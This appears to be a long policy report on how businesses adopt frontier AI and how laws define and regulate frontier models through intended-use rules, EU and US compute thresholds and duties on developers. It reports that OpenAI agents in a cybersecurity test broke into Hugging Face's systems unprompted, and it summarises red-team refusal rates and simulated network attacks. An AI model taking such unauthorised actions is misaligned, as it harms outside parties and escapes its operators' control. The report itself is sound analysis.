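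The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. That is close to the index from Ramp, a payments company that tracks spending by more than 85,000 firms. Inc. Russia reports that the index reached 56.8% in October, but warns that Ramp's customers are more digital than the average firm. The Census figure of about a quarter is the better guide to American businesses overall.

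Ramp's data are more useful for showing how unevenly firms spend. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the median firm in the top 1% spent about $10,200 per employee. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a use. Frontier AI meets the test of wide use if any use counts, but intensive use is still concentrated in software and a small number of firms.

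### From more code to more software

The evidence of steady improvement is much clearer. Benchmark scores have risen quickly since 2023, and Ramp found that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in one month. The best evidence on complementary innovation also comes from software, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may use it privately. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three:

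| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a production function in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two inputs have equal weight, and *X* and *H* are the amounts of AI output and human effort relative to where they started, output at one stage is

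*Y* = (½*X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Doubling *X* while people do the same amount of work raises output by 21%. Making *X* infinite raises it by only 26%, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights.

Even the extra releases may not be gaining users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no rise in total use of new apps in their first three months. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study doesn't establish which, and it excludes software that companies write for their own staff.

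*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a company that sells software to other businesses. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company had bought AI coding tools with no limit on use.

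At one company, monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller initial effects of about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly distinguishable from zero at the usual standard. The researchers argue, reasonably, that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. They also regard the company as closer to an upper bound than an average because it is well equipped.

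The work piled up in code review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, although this measure misses slow-growing problems such as code that nobody understands. Automated review is a complementary innovation that the company needed before it could use all the code its agents were writing.

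How much AI raises programmers' output depends heavily on the tool and the user, as an older estimate suggests. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions in Americans' code in the programming language Python, and that it had raised output by 3.6%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates the gain to the end of 2024, before most programmers had agents, and adds that only experienced programmers benefited.

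### Profits and jobs

The gains are harder to find across whole companies. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of all respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI stayed about the same, at 37%, even though eight in ten said AI had made them personally more productive.

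All of this is self-reported. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to play down the benefits, which makes the flat profit figure more credible. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of profit and said it had brought significant value. Nearly three-quarters of these "high performers" had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. That fits the theory of complementary innovation, but well-run companies might redesign their workflows and profit from AI without one causing the other, and the group contained only 92 respondents.

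*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Such forecasts can overstate AI's effects. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

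Complementary innovation seems to be happening outside the software industry too. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Frontier AI therefore seems to be a general-purpose technology at an early stage. It has spread widely and is improving fast, but most firms have not yet made the changes that would let them profit from it.

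### Dependence on a few suppliers

In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, listed dependence on a few outside providers among the main risks of AI. In the British regulators' survey of the same year, the three most common suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. Inc. Russia reports that in Ramp's October 2026 data, 44.8% of the firms that paid for AI used Anthropic's models and 40.6% used OpenAI's.

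The simplest danger is an outage. On 11 December 2024, new monitoring software overloaded the systems that managed OpenAI's servers, and ChatGPT and the API were largely unavailable for about four hours. A firm can protect itself by keeping a backup model supplier, but both suppliers may depend on the same infrastructure company. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which routes traffic for many websites, left many people unable to reach either ChatGPT or Claude.

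Shared mistakes are harder to notice than outages. Suppose two banks each wrongly turn down 5% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, both banks refuse 0.25% of sound applicants. If both rely on the same model and it makes the same mistakes, they refuse the same 5%, and applying to the other bank doesn't help those people. Lenders that shared a credit score already had this problem. Frontier models could extend it to hiring, insurance and any other field where firms buy the same judgement from the same developer.

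Switching is easier than it was with conventional systems because rival models accept similar requests. But the bank's instructions and tests were written for one model, and a replacement may fail on cases the old one handled. The developers also depend on their heaviest users and would suffer if a few of them cut back. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the firms in its data provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from all the firms in the data.

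### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people should expect slow and uneven returns from AI. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy over decades, at a pace set largely by people and institutions. The term allows for large effects, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

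They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate steps. A new model can appear every few months. Turning it into a product takes longer, because a model that usually does a job well may still fail too often to be trusted with it. Workers then have to learn the product, managers have to reorganise around it, and regulators and courts have to settle who is responsible when it fails. Faster progress in AI methods doesn't shorten these later steps by much.

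The delay is longest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hospitals and other cautious users still rely heavily on simple, older statistical models, and that even these can perform poorly. One widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks as a guide to economic effects, because a test such as the bar exam covers only a small part of a lawyer's work.

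Electricity is a historical example of slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Many early owners simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

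Much of the current evidence fits this account. The share of McKinsey's survey respondents who credit AI with any profit barely changed in a year, and use of new apps has not grown with their number. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller effect is uncertain. At the past year's pace, half of American businesses would be using AI in about three years. That is much faster than the spread of electricity but still gradual, and it counts businesses that use AI only a little.

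The best reply is *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It argues that people take up AI without waiting for their institutions, as many doctors and programmers have done. More importantly, the companies that build AI can use it to speed up their own AI research. They can do this without hospitals changing their procedures or regulators approving a product, so capabilities could advance very far while the rest of the economy was still adapting.

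A software company's records support part of this. Before June 2025, almost none of the pull requests in He and colleagues' data carried the company's label for AI-written work, but by April 2026 about 90% did. When human reviewers could not keep up, the company automated much of the reviewing within months. Demirer and colleagues' ceiling holds only while people are still needed at the later stages, and they say that better models could take over more of those stages.

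Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for hospitals, courts and banks than for software companies and AI laboratories, which can rewrite most of their own rules. Even there, the company took ten months to double pull requests per developer, and nobody measured how much more useful software its customers got.

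## Why do rules written for single-purpose AI fit frontier models badly?

Governments have mostly regulated AI by its use. Software that checks X-rays must meet medical rules and software that ranks job applicants must meet employment rules, even if both contain the same type of neural network. This approach depends on somebody saying what the software is for. The makers of conventional AI can do that easily because they built it for one task, but the developer of a frontier model can't.

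### Clearing a medical device for one purpose

In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Annalise-AI to sell software that checks chest X-rays for five problems, including a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs and a fractured vertebra. When the software detects a possible case of one of these, it alerts the program that manages the hospital's queue of unread X-rays, so that a doctor can look at that X-ray sooner.

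Annalise-AI had to start by stating what its software was for. The FDA (2025) cleared it to help clinicians qualified to interpret chest X-rays decide which ones to read first, for patients aged 22 or older. Clinicians are not supposed to base a diagnosis on it alone or use it to rule out a problem.

Once the purpose is clear, the regulator can work out who might be hurt. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the rule for this type of product, lists the risks. If the software misses a collapsed lung, that patient may wait too long for treatment. If it raises a false alarm, other patients wait longer. A hospital might also use it on the wrong group of patients or with an incompatible scanner, or a doctor might treat an alert as a diagnosis. The rule requires testing and labelling to deal with these risks.

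Annalise-AI tested the software on 3,252 X-rays from four American hospital sites, none of which it had used in training. At least two radiologists judged each X-ray, and a third settled disagreements. At one setting, the software caught 95.0% of collapsed lungs and raised no alarm on 94.1% of the X-rays without one. If 20 of a hospital's 1,000 X-rays showed a collapsed lung, the software would flag 19 of them and raise about 58 false alarms. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms to about 32 but catch only 18 of the collapsed lungs. A hospital can weigh these numbers because they measure how well the software does the job the hospital wants done.

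The responsibilities are also clear. The company must test the product, describe its limits on the label and report injuries. For example, it tested the software for spinal fractures only on upright patients, so the label warns that results may differ for patients lying on their backs. The hospital's clinicians must still read every X-ray.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 AI devices that the FDA has authorised. For most of them, as for Annalise-AI's software, the company showed that its product was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The comparison includes the product's intended use, so a product without an intended use could not be authorised this way.

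### The European list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act applies the same approach beyond medicine. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, it names specific uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness.

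The bank's default model is therefore high-risk. Its fraud detector is not, because the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, and its spam filter is not on the list. All three could use similar mathematics, but the Act treats them differently because wrongly refusing someone a loan harms them more than misfiling their email.

The default model's purpose is to estimate whether an applicant will stop paying, and the people at risk are mainly the applicants. Once the high-risk rules take effect, the provider (whoever develops the system and puts it into use under its own name) will have to examine the training data for bias, test the system's accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer (the organisation that uses it) will have to follow the instructions, put competent staff in charge and watch for problems. A deployer that scores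 people's credit will also have to assess the effect on their fundamental rights before using the system. The bank built the model it uses, so it has both sets of duties.

### The same steps for a frontier model

A frontier developer cannot name a single purpose for its model. "Answering questions and doing work on a computer" is accurate but too broad to help a regulator decide what to test. The developer can rule out particular uses, but users may ignore this. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), which studies health law at Harvard, gives the example of ChatGPT Health, a product that draws on health records users upload. OpenAI's marketing says it is not a diagnostic tool, but the company acknowledges that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health. The centre argues that such a disclaimer isn't enough to avoid FDA regulation. That is reasonable for a product with "Health" in its name. But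 if actual use were enough to classify the underlying model, the model would count as a medical device, a credit scorer and an exam marker at once.

The people a frontier model might hurt are also much harder to identify. Annalise-AI's software affects patients in a hospital's queue, while a frontier model can affect almost anyone, including people who have never used it, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

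Testing a model against its intended purpose fails because nobody knows what inputs it will receive. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that medical devices built on generative AI may accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks and give different outputs for similar inputs. A test on 3,252 questions about chest pain would provide little evidence about the model's advice on children's medicines, and none about its legal advice.

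In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency's discussion paper cites two studies that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current review process. The FDA is considering testing a device's competence roughly as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. Under this approach, it would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model on its own.

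The division of duties also fails when a company builds a product on somebody else's model. An FDA advisory committee warned that the company may struggle to supply evidence such as error rates and stress test results. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* adds that the model's vendor may trigger an update, so a device could change without its maker deciding to change it.

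Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use the original provider did not intend legally becomes the system's provider. If a bank started scoring loan applicants with a general chatbot, it would have to document and test the system even though it has never seen the training data.

European legislators had noticed the problem by 2023. The original 2021 proposal dealt almost entirely with uses of AI. After ChatGPT came out, they "scrambled" to change it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. They added separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models, including technical documentation.

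Regulation by use still works for a narrow product built on a general model. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, describes UpDoc's diabetes app, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Patients discuss their insulin with a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by their doctor. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc*, reports on scan-sorting software built on a medical foundation model. It has 14 cleared uses, each of which the FDA can check. Both companies made products with a definite purpose, but rules for those products do not cover what else the underlying models can do.

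### The case for duties on the developer

Supporters of frontier rules argue that some of those other abilities are too dangerous to leave unregulated until somebody uses them. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a model that finds flaws in software helps companies repair them but also helps criminals exploit them.

Breaking into a computer is already a crime, and a criminal won't register as a deployer or write a risk assessment. The developer can at least train the model to refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious accounts and limit the strongest abilities to users it has checked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes all of these measures for GPT-6 Astra. When testers tried to trick the model into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.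 About one attempt in twelve still succeeded, so the company also relies on monitoring.

The developer is the only party that can retrain the model. A hospital that finds a dangerous ability in the model can block it in its own product, but not in other companies' products.

A frontier model can cause harm before it goes on sale. Annalise-AI's software couldn't delay anyone's treatment until a hospital installed it, so it made sense for the FDA to regulate it at the point of sale. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No customer was using the agents, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and now says that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as to release.

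The AI Act exempts most research and testing done before a product reaches the market. Theft also creates risk before release, because someone who steals a model's parameters can run the model themselves. CSIS found that nearly all the frontier frameworks it compared require developers to protect those parameters.

### Evidence of severe capabilities

These arguments matter much less if frontier models can't do anything especially dangerous. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues judged that no deployed foundation model could do so yet. There is now good evidence that some have dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, though the evidence in biology is weaker.

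The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks against company networks. In one 32-step simulation, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, AISI said the best models two years earlier could barely manage beginner-level tasks.

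Like METR, AISI estimates 80% time horizons, but for cybersecurity tasks. In February 2026, it calculated that these horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well on the longest tasks that the test could hardly measure their time horizons.

The simulated networks were small and had no defenders, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its results don't establish how these abilities would work against real systems with defenders.

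OpenAI's evidence on Astra partly fills this gap. OpenAI's safety policy rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can, without human guidance, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can, on its own, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach this level. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

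OpenAI was assessing its own product, and a reputation for great power can help sell a model. But the company also had reasons to avoid the rating, since it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and OpenAI restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The tests were run on widely used types of software rather than a simplified network, but no security team was trying to stop Astra.

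The best experiment on whether language models help novices with biology found no significant effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading language models, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The rest could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

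Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The margin of error for its main result runs from about a quarter to more than two and a half times the control group's success rate. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but it is little evidence about those of late 2026.

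AISI's own biology research is more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible, because writing a plan is different from carrying it out. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but they didn't complete the whole sequence more often. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory work depends so much on technique.

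### The case for regulating only use

Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who argue that AI is a normal technology, think most safety efforts are misdirected. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on what somebody does with it, and the model has no access to that information.

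Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to open a document. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. To stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. They make the same point about biology, where most of the questions a terrorist would ask are also ordinary questions about bioengineering.

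They conclude that the main defences should be where the attack happens, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which also work against phishing emails written by people. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also support testing models for dangerous abilities, but mainly to give defenders early warning, and they would have outside organisations lead the tests because developers have little reason to look for problems they can't fix.

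*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply, accepts that many precautions belong outside the model but argues that others work best inside it. It also argues that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

The reply is more convincing, especially after the events of 2026. Millions of people need help with emails, but very few need a working attack on an unknown browser flaw, so a developer can restrict that ability without inconveniencing most of its customers. It can also check who customers are before granting access, as OpenAI does for advanced cybersecurity work, which provides some of the missing context. The July break-in involved no malicious user, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote mainly about misuse, say their argument applies less strongly to accidents.

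Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case with open-weight models, which developers can't monitor or withdraw after release, so defences elsewhere matter much more. Even for these models, the early warning Narayanan and Kapoor want depends on testers seeing a model before release, which a law could require developers to allow.

### Why discrimination and privacy are left to other laws

American frontier AI laws cover only extreme harm, which Maldonado describes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* as mass casualties or damage in the billions of dollars. Other laws, such as Colorado's statute on automated decisions and Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act, cover discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, and apply to how people use a system. Maldonado wants to keep the two kinds of law separate so that the frontier category doesn't become a catch-all.

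This makes good sense for discrimination. Suppose the bank uses a frontier model to help decide on loans. Whether the decisions are unfair to one group depends on the instructions, the information about each applicant, the cut-off and who applies. The bank can compare refusal rates between groups, but the developer doesn't have the records to do so. The bank's old default model, with its thirty inputs, could discriminate just as badly, and it would not be covered if the only rule against unfair lending were in a frontier law.

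European law separates the two less strictly. Maldonado says that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models narrows systemic risk to four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSIS reads the code as also covering risks to fundamental rights. Both descriptions have some basis. The code singles out those four dangers for every developer that signs it, but it also tells developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

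Privacy is harder to cover with rules on use. Such rules can apply to a hospital that pastes patients' records into a chatbot, but a developer decides to train on personal information before anyone uses the model. The model can also memorise some of that information and later repeat it to a stranger. General data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR can apply to both the hospital and the developer, whether or not the model is at the frontier.

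## How do current laws define a frontier model?

Most recent laws and bills on frontier models combine a test of how general the model is with a threshold for training compute, and American ones often add a test of the developer's revenue. The compute threshold, which largely determines which models are covered, is 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the European Union and 10<sup>26</sup> in the American and South Korean rules.

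The table gives the position at the start of December 2026. "Broad, general, adaptable" stands for a three-part American test of generality, explained below.

| Instrument | Status | Test of generality | Compute line (FLOP) | Money line | Who may change the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | In force since August 2025 | Competent at a wide range of distinct tasks | 10<sup>23</sup>, as guidance only | None | Commission, by revising its guidelines |
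| EU AI Act: model with systemic risk | In force since August 2025 | As above | 10<sup>25</sup>, as a presumption | None | Commission, by delegated act |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Broad data and many contexts, in the main definition only | 10<sup>26</sup>, as an interim line | None | Department of Commerce |
| California SB 1047 (final draft) | Vetoed September 2024 | None | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100m, or $10m for fine-tuning | State agency, for compute only |
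| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Broad, general, adaptable | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500m adds duties | Legislature, with yearly advice |
| New York RAISE Act (amended) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Broad, general, adaptable | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500m adds duties | Legislature, with yearly advice |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; many duties start in 2028 | Broad, general, adaptable | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500m adds duties | Legislature, with yearly advice |
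| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Broad, general, adaptable | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $50m to be covered, above $500m to be "large" | Its definitions name no agency |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committees since July 2026 | Broad, general, adaptable | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue and spending tests add duties | Commerce official, upwards only |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | In force since January 2026 | None | 10<sup>26</sup> | None for this duty | Government, by decree |

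### Tests of generality

California's SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the two federal texts have reused this definition almost word for word.

A model has to meet all three conditions. AlphaFold could not be a frontier model in California, however much compute its training took, because Google DeepMind trained it on protein data to do one job. The vetoed SB 1047 had no such conditions. It covered any AI model above its compute and cost thresholds, which would have included a chess engine if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million.

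European law puts more weight on what a model can do than on what its developer designed it for. The definition in an annotated copy of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 51* requires a model to be competent at a wide range of tasks, to display "significant generality", and to be usable in many different systems and applications. The definition applies however the company puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before a market release.

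That still leaves unclear where generality begins, so in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. According to *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the model should have taken at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and be able to generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. It must also be competent at a wide range of tasks. The training figure is only a guide, because a smaller model can qualify if it is general enough, and a larger one can fall outside if it does a specific job such as modelling the weather. The guidelines don't define "significant generality", so borderline cases will depend on the Commission's judgement.

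### Counting the operations

For a language model of the usual design, training compute is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* and *D* again stand for parameters and training tokens. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for those *N* is the number of parameters in use.

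The formula gives 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Even this 2020 model is therefore above the Commission's guide figure for general-purpose models, but its total is about one-thirtieth of the threshold for systemic risk.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The model passes the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> after about 4 trillion tokens, a tenth of the way through, and finishes pretraining just below the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The company then uses 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 5% of the final total, for reinforcement learning. This brings the total to 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> and makes the model a frontier model under California law.

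A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. If the company uses 50,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and they average 40% of that speed, pretraining takes about 56 days. If the chips averaged 42% instead, the same 56 days would come to 1.008 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the model would have crossed the American threshold before any reinforcement learning. The Commission's guidelines accept either method. The state definitions don't prescribe one, so a company this close to the threshold would be wise to assume it has crossed it.

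### Training after the first run

Under California's SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York and Illinois use the same words. The interim definition in Executive Order 14110 covered models "trained using" more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and did not mention later training.

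The EU AI Act counts compute more broadly. Recital 111, one of the Act's explanatory passages, includes the compute used in all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model).

Counting the computation used to generate synthetic data could determine whether a model near the threshold is a frontier model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model would use 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to generate 6 trillion of the company's 40 trillion training tokens. Under the European method, this would bring the new model's total to 1.008 × 10<sup>26</sup>, even without reinforcement learning. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. If California counts only the training itself, the total is still 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, below the state's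 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, and the model is not a frontier model there.

Under the EU's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the model above, which took 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a third is about 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of the compute threshold for the original model's category. That is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. A bank that fine-tunes a frontier model on its own letters would use far less compute than this.

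American law is less clear about companies that modify existing models. If a start-up downloads an open-weight model that its developer trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and fine-tunes it with another 10<sup>22</sup>, the result is a frontier model, because SB 53 counts the original training run. But the statute defines a frontier *developer* as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute to train the model. The start-up has not, so it probably has no duties under the law.

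New York uses the same phrase, but the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits it. That version covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" with computing power above the threshold. A court would probably reach the same result for the start-up, but the start-up's lawyers would have more room to dispute it.

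Companies that do no training are less likely to count as frontier developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the New York law as excluding those that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them. On that reading, the bank's assistant for customers in arrears would not make either the bank or the software company that built it a frontier developer.

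### A presumption in Europe

The top category in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act is for models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The British government used similar "match or exceed" wording in 2023. To make the definition workable, the EU also sets a numerical threshold. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to belong in the category, though its developer can try to rebut that presumption.

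The EU's 2026 revision of the Act kept the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that the models in the category may change as the state of the art advances.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. The company in the worked example would know before training began, because it had already chosen the number of parameters and tokens. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics, but the burden is on the developer to show this. If the Commission finds the arguments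 too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the category.

Heron and the botched training run, the two imaginary models from earlier, show how much the presumption matters. At 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Heron is above the European line but is not a frontier model in California. Its record scores would give its developer little basis for contesting the European presumption. The botched run is above both lines. Under European law, its developer could cite the poor results and ask the Commission to remove the model from the category, but California's law has no process for making such a request.

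The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. *Legal Considerations* lists seven criteria in all, including benchmark results and the number of users. Under the criterion on market reach, the Act presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

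A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations falls in the systemic-risk category without any designation, so reports that the Commission "has designated" a particular model should be treated with caution. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Readers can confirm whether the Commission has used its power to designate a model only from that list or a published decision.

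### A fixed line in the United States

The United States began with a definition based on dangerous capabilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. One such task was helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model could meet the definition even if its safeguards made it refuse every dangerous request.

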